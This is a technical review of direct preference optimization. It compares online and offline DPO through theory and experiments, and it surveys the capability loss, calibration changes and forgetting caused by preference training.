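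Suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The data compare only responses 1 and 2. With enough labels, DPO moves the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to response 3, which is the best one but which no labeller saw. Here, the falling probability of the chosen response is a good sign. But if response 3 were terrible, the labels and the trained policy would be the same. Whether drift toward unseen responses helps therefore depends on whether the network generalises in a way that matches people's preferences.

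### Coverage that improves with each round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, while *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how it changes during online training. The first batch of responses comes from the reference model and gives a rough estimate of the best policy. The updated policy is closer to the best one, so more of its responses are ones the best policy would write. Labels for its responses are therefore more informative, which makes the next update more accurate. If the first batch is too small, the policy may not get close enough to the best one for this process to start.

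Let $C$ be a measure of how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, $R$ a limit on how far the policy's parameters can be from the best ones, and ε the error allowed at the end. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

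With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs about 100,000 pairs and online training about 4,000. When coverage is poor, offline training needs many extra pairs for every improvement in accuracy, while online training needs them mostly in the early rounds.

The proof assumes a simple policy with fixed features that can represent the optimum. It also assumes that every new pair is labeled according to the true preferences. Under these assumptions, online training gets information about good responses that offline training never receives. The result therefore gives developers a reason to collect new labels, but it doesn't solve Swamy and colleagues' puzzle.

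Another theorem by Kim and colleagues comes closer to explaining an online advantage. It shows that when a policy learns from a fixed reward model's scores, repeated rounds of new responses quickly reduce the policy's error to the level of the reward model's own error. New responses can therefore help a policy learn what the reward model already encodes. But the theorem sets no limit on how well an offline version could do.

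They also propose filling half of each batch with responses selected in advance to reveal as much as possible about the reward. In theory, this mixture needs only two rounds, no matter how poor the initial coverage is. If that holds for language models, other kinds of well-chosen responses can provide some of the benefit that online training gets from the policy's own responses.

An outside reward model labelled the responses in these experiments. On Reddit summaries, five rounds of online DPO were compared with five epochs of offline DPO on the first round's responses. Offline DPO soon stopped improving and got worse after the first epoch, while online DPO made large gains. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

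| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

Improving coverage should produce this steady rise, but so should training on recent responses, if that is all the policy needs. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Easier checking than writing

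Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response, such as a summary, is often easier than producing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model should find a fairly simple reward function that fits the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs but correspond to no simple reward.

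If this explanation is right, online training beats offline training because it builds in the assumption that good responses follow a simple standard. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since the assumption does not come from the preference pairs.

DPO also fits a reward function, so it may seem that it should benefit from simplicity too. But DPO writes its reward as a sum of token scores, and a token's score has to reflect everything that might follow it. The value that the optimal policy assigns to a partial response $s$ is

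$$q(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the ways the reference model might complete it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with β = 0.1. An opening that the reference model would complete correctly 10% of the time has a value of 0.77, and one that it would complete correctly 1% of the time has a value of 0.54. A policy has to learn such differences between openings. A reward model only has to tell whether the finished answer is correct.

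Two measurements support the idea that judging summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one did no better. Separate reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than implicit rewards did, even though both were learned from the same training pairs.

#### Making checking as hard as writing

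If online training beats offline training because checking a response is easier than writing one, its advantage should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, each time running a round of online DPO on a model already trained with offline DPO.

The first test used two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length. Writing a summary that short should be about as easy as judging one. In this setting, online DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point.

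The other test kept normal summaries but replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a particular human-written summary. To judge a summary by this standard, a reward model would need to know the human-written text, and a model with that knowledge could copy the text. Online DPO didn't improve the score, but another epoch of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

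Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so shortening the summaries also improves coverage. With ROUGE-L, the reward model can't infer the human-written summary of an unfamiliar post, so its scores are probably inaccurate. Online training should fail with an inaccurate reward model, regardless of why it usually does better.

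#### Evidence against other explanations, and against this one

Online training might beat offline training because extra pairs make it easier to find a good policy, even if they contain no new information. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate barely changed.

They also considered whether reward models make better use of varied data. To remove the variety, they had the SFT model write all the responses in the original dataset and GPT-4o label them. Online DPO starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO, but online DPO starting from the offline DPO model still improved that model. They take this as evidence that reward models don't need varied data to be useful. The results also fit the view that the source of the responses matters, since online training had no advantage when both methods used the SFT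 model's responses but regained it when the responses came from the newer model.

The explanation predicts that the gap will close with enough preference data, because the pairs would then fully determine the best policy. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, the gap stayed roughly constant. They reply that summarisation may need far more data than the full dataset contains, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested.

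Two earlier results are harder to reconcile with the idea that online training wins because a simple reward model's labels narrow the search. In Razin and colleagues' route-finding puzzle, a model's implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones almost perfectly, although the model couldn't write a valid route itself. An implicit reward can therefore learn an easy check even when the model hasn't learned to generate answers that pass it. And when Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from an online run, most of online training's advantage disappeared, although the pairs still had the same preference model's labels. If those labels were enough to narrow the search, the order of the pairs should matter much less.

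### Limited capacity

The equivalence proof assumes that networks can represent the functions they need to learn. Shi and colleagues found that when networks can't, RLHF, offline DPO and online DPO can each outperform the others. They call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the right answer.

The table shows the final policy's average true reward in each case, using the three responses from Gopalan and colleagues' example, which have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. We set β = 1, and the reference model gives each response a one-in-three chance. A limited policy has a single parameter, which makes the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. A limited reward model has the same constraint and must give these two responses opposite scores. RLHF and offline DPO receive unlimited labels for pairs from the reference model, while online DPO receives unlimited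 labels for pairs it generates itself.

| What is limited | Offline DPO | RLHF | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| The policy | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| The reward model | 1.58 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Both | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

RLHF outperforms DPO when only the policy is limited, as Gopalan and colleagues also found. Online DPO closes most of the gap in this example, but Shi and colleagues constructed another example where it closes none of the gap, even with a sampling method designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

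Offline DPO beats RLHF when only the reward model is limited, because RLHF loses information when it fits the reward model and can't recover it. DPO skips that step.

Online DPO outperforms RLHF when its policy and RLHF's reward model are limited in the same way. Online DPO keeps training on pairs of responses from its current policy, so it makes its errors on responses that matter less. RLHF fits its reward model only once, to the reference model's responses.

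Online DPO's advantage depends on new labels from the true preferences, so, like Kim and colleagues' main theorem, it doesn't address why online training can do better without new labels. The case with a limited policy is better evidence on that question, because RLHF still beats offline DPO when its reward model learns only from the pairs that offline DPO also has.

Shi and colleagues argue that this case is more common in practice, because a policy has to learn the value of every partial response and a reward model doesn't. Their experiments with GPT-2 Large followed the expected pattern when they froze half of the policy's layers or trained only the last part of the reward model.

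They also interpret some older results this way, suggesting that DPO beat PPO on film reviews in the original DPO experiments because PPO's reward model was weak. That can't be the full explanation, since DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

#### Limited data

Even when both models can represent the truth, DPO may need more data to find it. Shi and colleagues proved this for a task in which the model writes two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The reward model can exploit the fact that most features are irrelevant. DPO can't, because its score for the first token must also include the value of what might follow, and that value can depend on all the features. With $n$ preference pairs, and leaving out constants, the squared errors of the learned rewards are

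$$\text{reward model: at most } \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, 1,000 preference pairs give an error of at most 0.19 for the reward model and at least 1 for DPO. The two bounds meet at about 29,000 pairs, beyond which the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF.

This result is a precise version of the claim that reward models benefit from simple rewards, but it depends on a fitting method that explicitly favours solutions with few relevant features. Developers don't normally train reward models that way, so the result applies to ordinary training only if that also favours simple solutions.

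Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety and response quality. When data were scarce, separate reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards did. This supports the theorem's claim about learning rewards. It is weaker evidence about generating good responses, because ranking accuracy has poorly predicted the quality of a DPO model's responses.

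### How quickly online training learns

Other theoretical work analyses the regret of "greedy" training, meaning its total shortfall from the best possible result over all rounds. In greedy training, the policy always optimises the current reward estimate and never tries unpromising responses just to learn about them. In most reinforcement learning problems, a greedy learner can settle on a mediocre choice and never discover a better one.

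Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy keeps each response's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's, so training never stops sampling any response. Regret over $T$ rounds then grows only in proportion to $\log T$. At β = 0.1, however, the factor is about 22,000, and it also multiplies the bound on regret. A response that the reference model writes once in a billion samples could still take a very long time to appear.

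Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtained a stronger result than Wu and colleagues by using an easier criterion. Wu and colleagues test whether the policy has the right probability for every response, while Kang tests only whether the response that the learned reward ranks highest is really the best one. Kang calls the shortfall from the best response "temperature-zero regret". For both greedy online RLHF and online DPO, the total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long training continues. In a simulation with six possible responses, the errors had almost vanished before round 100.

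The result explains why online training can learn quickly, but not why offline training should do worse. Kang also proved that offline regret falls exponentially with the number of pairs, and the offline bound lacks a large constant that appears in the online one. The proofs assume that the best response beats every other by some minimum margin and that the true reward is one the model can learn.

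The measure also leaves out much of what makes language models hard to train. With six responses, a program can score them all and pick the best one. A language model has far too many possible responses to score, so a reward model that would rank the best one first is useful only if the policy can find that response.

### How people perceive probability

In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues offer a psychological explanation based on prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics of how people misjudge probabilities when they make decisions. They argue that human satisfaction depends on how likely people perceive a model's possible responses to be. They prove that sampling from the current policy approximates this perceived distribution better than an old dataset does, and that the clipping in PPO and GRPO reproduces a known bias in how people perceive probability.

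The explanation based on human perception led to the offline method that matched online training and can reportedly run up to six times faster. But the method's success doesn't show that human perception is the reason. Clipping and updates to the reference model also limit how far each step can move the policy, which could help regardless of perception. The method also worked on tasks where a program checks the answers, and it is hard to see why human perception should matter there.

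### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two-word summaries change coverage and the difficulty of writing at the same time. Two artificial tasks could separate them.

In a number puzzle, the model sees eight numbers and a target, and must name the subset whose sum is closest to the target without writing out any reasoning. In each pair of answers, the one with the closer sum is preferred. There are only 256 possible answers, so if researchers draw the pairs uniformly at random, no policy can make an answer more than 256 times as likely as it is in the data. The data therefore have good coverage, but finding the best subset is much harder than checking a sum.

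In a cipher task, the model replaces each of 100 letters according to a table in the prompt, and the response with fewer mistakes is preferred. Writing a response and checking it both take one look-up per letter. The data has poor coverage if every response comes from a weak model that makes at least 30 mistakes.

On each task, researchers would train one policy with offline DPO and another with online DPO, whose reward model would be trained on the same pairs. The explanations predict different results.

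| Main cause of the gap | Number puzzle | Cipher | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | Little or no gap | Clear gap | A KL penalty on the policy's own samples |
| Checking is easier than writing | Clear gap | Little or no gap | Many more labelled pairs |
| The policy has too little capacity | Clear gap | Little or no gap | A larger policy |
| Old responses are poor training data | Clear gap | Clear gap | Only more recent responses |

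Easier checking and limited capacity are two explanations that predict the same pattern across the two tasks, so researchers would have to vary the amount of data and the size of the policy separately to tell them apart. More preference pairs can't help a policy that can't represent a good solution, though a larger policy may still need many pairs to find one.

Another online run, using correct labels for the new responses instead of the reward model's labels, would measure how much new information adds. The researchers should also shuffle the pairs from the original online run and train on them offline. If the shuffled pairs work as well as online training, its advantage comes from the pairs and their labels, for example through better coverage or the reward model's simpler standard. If they work no better than the original data, as in most of Tang and colleagues' tests, the policy needs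 to train on responses while it is still likely to write them.

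## How much capability DPO training costs

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave better. Askell and colleagues discussed such losses in 2021, before DPO existed. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that training InstructGPT with RLHF lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, and later papers credit the term to them. Some models lost no measurable capability after DPO training, but at least one could no longer write anything.

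### How to measure the loss

The basic method is to run the same benchmarks before and after training. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define the loss as the average fall in score over $K$ benchmarks:

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[c_k(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - c_k(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $c_k$ is the score on benchmark $k$, so a positive $F$ means the model got worse. $F$ was between 0 and 2 points for most of the preference data subsets used in DPO training.

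Measuring the capability lost to DPO requires comparing the trained model with its reference model, because a comparison with the pretrained model would also include the effects of SFT and every other training stage. An average score can rise even when particular abilities decline. For example, offline DPO raised the 70B Apertus model's overall average by 2 points but lowered its knowledge score by 3.

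An answer marked wrong may be correct but written in a form that the scoring program rejects, so a lower score doesn't always mean a lost ability. Format errors should be counted separately from lost knowledge, because a few lines of code can often fix the format but can't restore the knowledge.

### One training run, three different losses

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the alignment tax on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Yuan first fine-tuned the model to answer questions about the financial filings of American companies, then ran DPO on 549 preference pairs. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred response was a long analytical answer, and the rejected one was a shortened copy with its numbers and dates removed. In the rest, the preferred response was a correct call to a software tool, and the rejected one was the same call with the wrong tool name.

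Unlike standard DPO, the loss used the average log-probability per token, because the model could otherwise have told most pairs apart by length alone. It also added an SFT retention term to keep the chosen responses likely. Yuan ran the training eight times with different random seeds.

The tests covered three tasks with 160 items each. For extraction, the model had to pull a company, a section and a date out of a passage. For tool calls, it had to write a request in JSON, a structured data format. For routing, it had to reply with one of five labels describing the user's question.

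An ordinary significance test can miss a loss because the sample is small, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that an ability survived. Yuan used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is small. A task counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for the change, computed both across seeds and across test items, lay within 5 points of zero. The change also had to stay within that range in at least seven of the eight runs. Yuan fixed these rules before running six of the eight seeds but did not register the plan externally.

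| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | 90% interval across items | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

Yuan had hypothesized that DPO would preserve all three. The formula above gives a tax of 11.4 points, which doesn't represent the result on any one task. On tool calls, where the loss was small, the trained models failed 45 times on items that the starting model had got right. In 35 of these cases, they chose the correct tool but entered the wrong company.

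#### The damage window

Yuan also tested checkpoints along the way. The next table shows routing, averaged over the eight runs.

| Margin | Correct label | Invalid label | Wrong but valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.1 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.1 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.1 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.7 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The largest drop, 23 points, came between margins of about 1 and 3, which Yuan calls the damage window. In many of the new errors there, the model invented a label from the question, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", in the capitalised style of the real ones. These errors became rarer later in training, but the model kept getting worse at choosing among the valid labels, so the partial recovery in accuracy after a margin of 3 came entirely from better formatting.

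Some of the damage fell outside the window. Routing had already lost about 9 points after 20 training steps. The learning rate started at its full value, which may have caused part of this early loss.

#### A collapse that did not happen

Extraction accuracy also appeared to drop at a margin of about 3, because the models had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". A strict comparison with the key gave an average accuracy of 61.6%, down from 97.5% before DPO. When the scoring program treated the two forms as equal, accuracy was 98.8%. By the end of training, only 9% of answers still had the unexpected form.

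Yuan found this in a pilot run and changed the scoring rule before the main experiment. A researcher who kept the strict rule would have reported a catastrophic loss of an ability the model still had. The change of format still causes problems for a developer whose software expects "Item 1", until someone adapts the software.

#### What the result leaves open

The retention term appears to have worked as intended. Chosen responses were about as likely after training as before, and at least 96% of the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. Routing still fell by 30 points, so preventing likelihood displacement is not enough to prevent the alignment tax.

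The drop in probability was also a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. The log-probability of the correct test answers fell by 1.04 nats per token for tool calls and 1.47 for routing, but accuracy fell almost nine times as much for routing. Yuan suggests that a rigid JSON structure may keep the model's top choice correct even when its probability falls.

It is unclear why routing lost the most accuracy. Yuan points out that a one-label reply is very different from the long answers that dominate the preference data. DPO also trained the same small adapter as SFT, so it may have overwritten what the adapter had just learned. SFT had covered tool calls and routing labels, the two tasks that lost accuracy, but had no examples in the extraction format. Three tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

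The experiment included no run without the retention term and none with the standard DPO loss, so it can't show which part of the recipe caused the capability loss. The preference pairs were artificial and easy to tell apart, and the adapter changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters.

The training was also very strong. At β = 0.5, a margin of 7 per token means a gap of 14 nats per token, which makes each token of a rejected response about 1.2 million times less likely on average. Li and colleagues estimate that standard DPO at β = 0.1 almost stops widening the gap once it reaches about 0.3 nats per token. Yuan trained with weights compressed to 4 bits. With uncompressed weights, the same adapters produced a margin of only about 3 per token, which is still a gap of 6 nats per token, or 20 times Li and colleagues' figure.

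### Changing β

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, studied training strength by running DPO on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. Each run had 200 training steps. Pollanen then tested the models on 14 short questions about logic, arithmetic, format, negation and resistance to false claims. A model's score on a question is the log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so a positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability per token.

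The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B. The last column is the margin divided by β, which equals the gap between the two log-ratios. This assumes that Pollanen's margin includes the factor β, as the usual definition does.

| β | Logic | Format | Negation | Margin | Gap, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | +4.25 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | −0.13 | +5.12 | 3.8 | 1,900 |
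| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | +3.61 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | +3.83 | 5.0 | 560 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 | +3.66 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | +3.67 | 4.5 | 375 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | −1.17 | +3.17 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | +2.02 | 8.3 | 83 |

The logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen describes this narrow band as a phase transition that a coarser sweep would miss. But the score averages just three questions, and at β = 0.01 the model got only one of them right. Repeated runs at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest of the positive scores. Five runs at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29, so logic may really be better there, but the edges of the band could easily be noise. The other two models showed no such band.

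Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", the opposite of its usual role. If the last column is right, the models at the smallest β moved furthest from their starting point, as expected, and one of them had the best format score of all. In that case, models that move further don't always lose more ability. The sweep doesn't show how much ability the models lost through DPO, because Pollanen reports no scores from before training.

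For LLaMA-2-7B, the margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the sweep, so runs with larger margins tended to have worse logic. For Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27. Pollanen rightly concludes that developers shouldn't choose β to maximize the margin. The correlation is weaker evidence that growing margins damage logic, because β multiplies the margin and differs between runs. Yuan's checkpoints are better evidence on that question because they show how the margin changes within single runs at a fixed β.

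Pollanen also tested whether losses persist after β changes. Some Mistral-7B runs used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, while others used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the runs that started at 0.02 had worse average scores for logic (−0.12 against +0.29), format (−1.02 against −0.76) and resistance to false claims (−1.71 against −0.75), although the last difference was not statistically significant.

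Pollanen attributes the loss to the time spent at the higher β and finds it striking that twice as much training made the models worse, though extra DPO training often does. Lowering β did not restore what the models had lost. Without a 400-step run at β = 0.01 for comparison, it is unclear whether β or the length of training caused the loss.

### Confidence and correctness

A model can keep its accuracy but become less reliable because its calibration worsens. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives an 80% probability should be correct 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) counts a loss of calibration as part of the alignment tax, because users get no warning when an overconfident model is wrong.

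DPO could plausibly cause overconfidence, because with one label per pair it tends to exaggerate people's preferences. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this tendency to favour one option too strongly carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter even when that letter is wrong.

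Xiao and colleagues measured calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.20 for three DPO-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, they picked these models partly because their calibration was poor, and they mention that the official chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated. A fourth model, Vicuna 7B, had an error of 0.14. They classify it as an RLHF model but describe its training as fine-tuning on user conversations, which is SFT. Some of the DPO models' overconfidence may therefore come from training stages before DPO.

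The damage was easy to repair. Fine-tuning the three DPO models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions cut their errors to between 0.02 and 0.07 and slightly raised their accuracy.

In a more controlled comparison, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026, *Know When You're Wrong*) trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same data, which covered the seven tasks used for testing. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

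| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error fell after DPO. Xie and colleagues explain that the model was still overconfident but got more answers right, which narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. However, its confidence became a slightly worse guide to which answers were wrong, and a much worse one on school mathematics problems, where the separation between right and wrong answers fell from 0.773 to 0.629. A system that relies on low confidence to flag errors for human review would catch fewer of them.

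Qwen3-4B had already been trained with reinforcement learning and started out overconfident, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) includes one comparison that starts from an SFT model, Mistral-7B, whose scores were nearly the same before and after DPO.

The most alarming numbers concern whole training pipelines. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained models and their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but when three model families were tested with the same plain prompts for both versions, the chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many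 confident errors.

These chat models had been through several training stages, so their problems can't all be attributed to DPO. Huang and colleagues followed one series of Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They report that SFT made the model less likely to give alternative answers, and that preference training then widened the gap between its top choice and the rest. They also found that a version of DPO with a limit on the margin produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO over several epochs. This is better evidence that DPO's growing margins contribute to the problem, at least in long training runs.

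### Whether online training avoids the tax

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured benchmark accuracy before and after online DPO. The paper mainly compared clever ways of choosing training pairs with random choice, and the clever ways mostly did no better. The table shows the average change in accuracy with random pairs over seven benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about common sense and science. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The judge is the model that labelled the responses.

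| Training prompts | Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −5.3 ± 1.5 | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | −1.3 ± 1.6 | 0.0 ± 0.9 | −9.6 ± 15.9 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | +0.2 ± 0.1 | +1.2 ± 0.1 | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | +0.1 ± 0.2 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | +2.2 ± 0.9 | +0.8 ± 0.2 | +1.3 ± 0.8 |
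| Helpfulness | Skywork | −1.6 ± 4.7 | +0.6 ± 0.7 | +1.3 ± 0.4 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | +1.1 ± 0.6 | +0.9 ± 0.5 | +1.2 ± 0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | −10.4 ± 17.9 | −9.4 ± 15.8 | −9.6 ± 17.1 |

In most settings accuracy did not fall, and it often rose a little. Where the mean loss was large, some seeds had collapsed while others had not, as Oh and colleagues confirm. For example, a mean change of −10.4 points with a standard deviation of 17.9 is what three runs produce if two barely change and the third loses about 31 points. The exception is Qwen3-1.7B with the DeBERTa judge, where all three runs seem to have lost several points.

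In one run, Gemma-2B's replies to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 every reply was empty. The Beaver judge's preferences did not reveal this collapse, since it preferred the trained model to the starting one in more than 70% of comparisons.

DeBERTa, a small and older reward model, did no harm as a judge on two of the three sets of prompts, although Oh and colleagues emphasise the danger of weak judges like it. There were also collapses on UltraFeedback with the much stronger Skywork model as judge. The GPT-5 models look safest, and in a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, scores changed by no more than 0.3 points with three of them. But the runs with GPT-5 judges also used a learning rate one-fifth as high as the other runs, which may explain their stability.

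Online training therefore does not reliably prevent capability loss. These experiments had no offline runs for comparison, so they can't show whether online training reduces the loss on average. Results from other groups are mixed. For Apertus 70B, online DPO preserved knowledge and mathematics better than offline DPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the Math500 score by 12 points.

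### Why some studies find no loss

Other results are similar to the mostly flat ones of Oh and colleagues. The comparison of 240 training runs found almost no change on general benchmarks across its DPO variants, and DPO raised average accuracy in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. These findings don't contradict a 30-point loss on routing, because the studies differ in what they tested, what they trained on and how hard they trained.

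General benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to prefer the right option to a few others, so it can pass even if it has become worse at producing the answer on its own. DPO has done the most damage on routing labels, programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems, which must be correct from start to finish. A test that compares the probabilities of fixed options would not detect the formatting changes that Yuan saw.

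Including an ability in the preference pairs gives it some protection against loss. Xie and colleagues trained on the same seven tasks they tested. Lanchantin and colleagues eliminated the loss in mathematics by adding mathematics prompts to the chat prompts. But this protection is incomplete and sometimes unnecessary. In Yuan's experiment, tool calls lost a little accuracy despite having their own preference pairs, while extraction lost almost none even though it had no pairs.

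Training strength varies most of all, even among runs that all use DPO. One run may end with a gap of a fraction of a nat per token and another with a gap of 14. The learning rate, β, the number of epochs and whether the loss averages over tokens all affect this gap, so a finding of no capability loss holds only for settings similar to the ones tested.

Studies with few runs can also miss capability loss. Online DPO with the Skywork judge on UltraFeedback seems to have destroyed one model in three and left the other two unharmed. If a recipe fails at that rate, a study with a single run has a two-in-three chance of reporting no loss.

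## What causes the capability loss and what reduces it

SFT and reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's abilities, so the losses after DPO may come mostly from how much training changes the model, not from DPO itself. If so, DPO should weaken abilities no more than other training that changes the model by the same amount, and developers should be able to reduce the losses without changing the DPO objective.

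### Forgetting

A neural network stores all its abilities in the same parameters. Training on a new task changes those parameters to lower the new task's loss, which has no term for the old tasks, so the network can get worse at them. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference in 1989, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. On this account, the alignment tax is the same forgetting, caused by training on people's preferences.

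A small training step of $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$ changes the old task's loss by about $-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{new}}\rangle$, where $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the gradients of the new and old tasks' losses. The old ability therefore gets worse when the inner product is negative and improves when it is positive.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget after SFT and after online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts for each task. In mathematics, for example, SFT trained the model to imitate correct solutions from DeepSeek R1, while GRPO rewarded the model's own correct solutions, with no KL penalty. They measured what the language models forgot with six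 general benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval.

Dozens of runs with different settings allowed comparisons between models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO improved on the new task with almost no change on the general benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy only with large losses on those benchmarks, and the losses were greatest after training on mathematics. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

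The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task's prompts, which developers can measure without testing any old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues established the relationship in a small network that sorted handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had trained with SFT or reinforcement learning. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

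Reinforcement learning changes the model less than SFT does because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 40% of the time, correctly in another wording 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding correct answers can double those shares to 80% and 20%, which makes the model always right at a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original. SFT on a dataset containing only the second wording also makes the model always right, but it pushes that wording toward 100%, which is 2.3 nats from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with rewards of 0 or 1, basic reinforcement learning converges to the perfect policy closest to the original one, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

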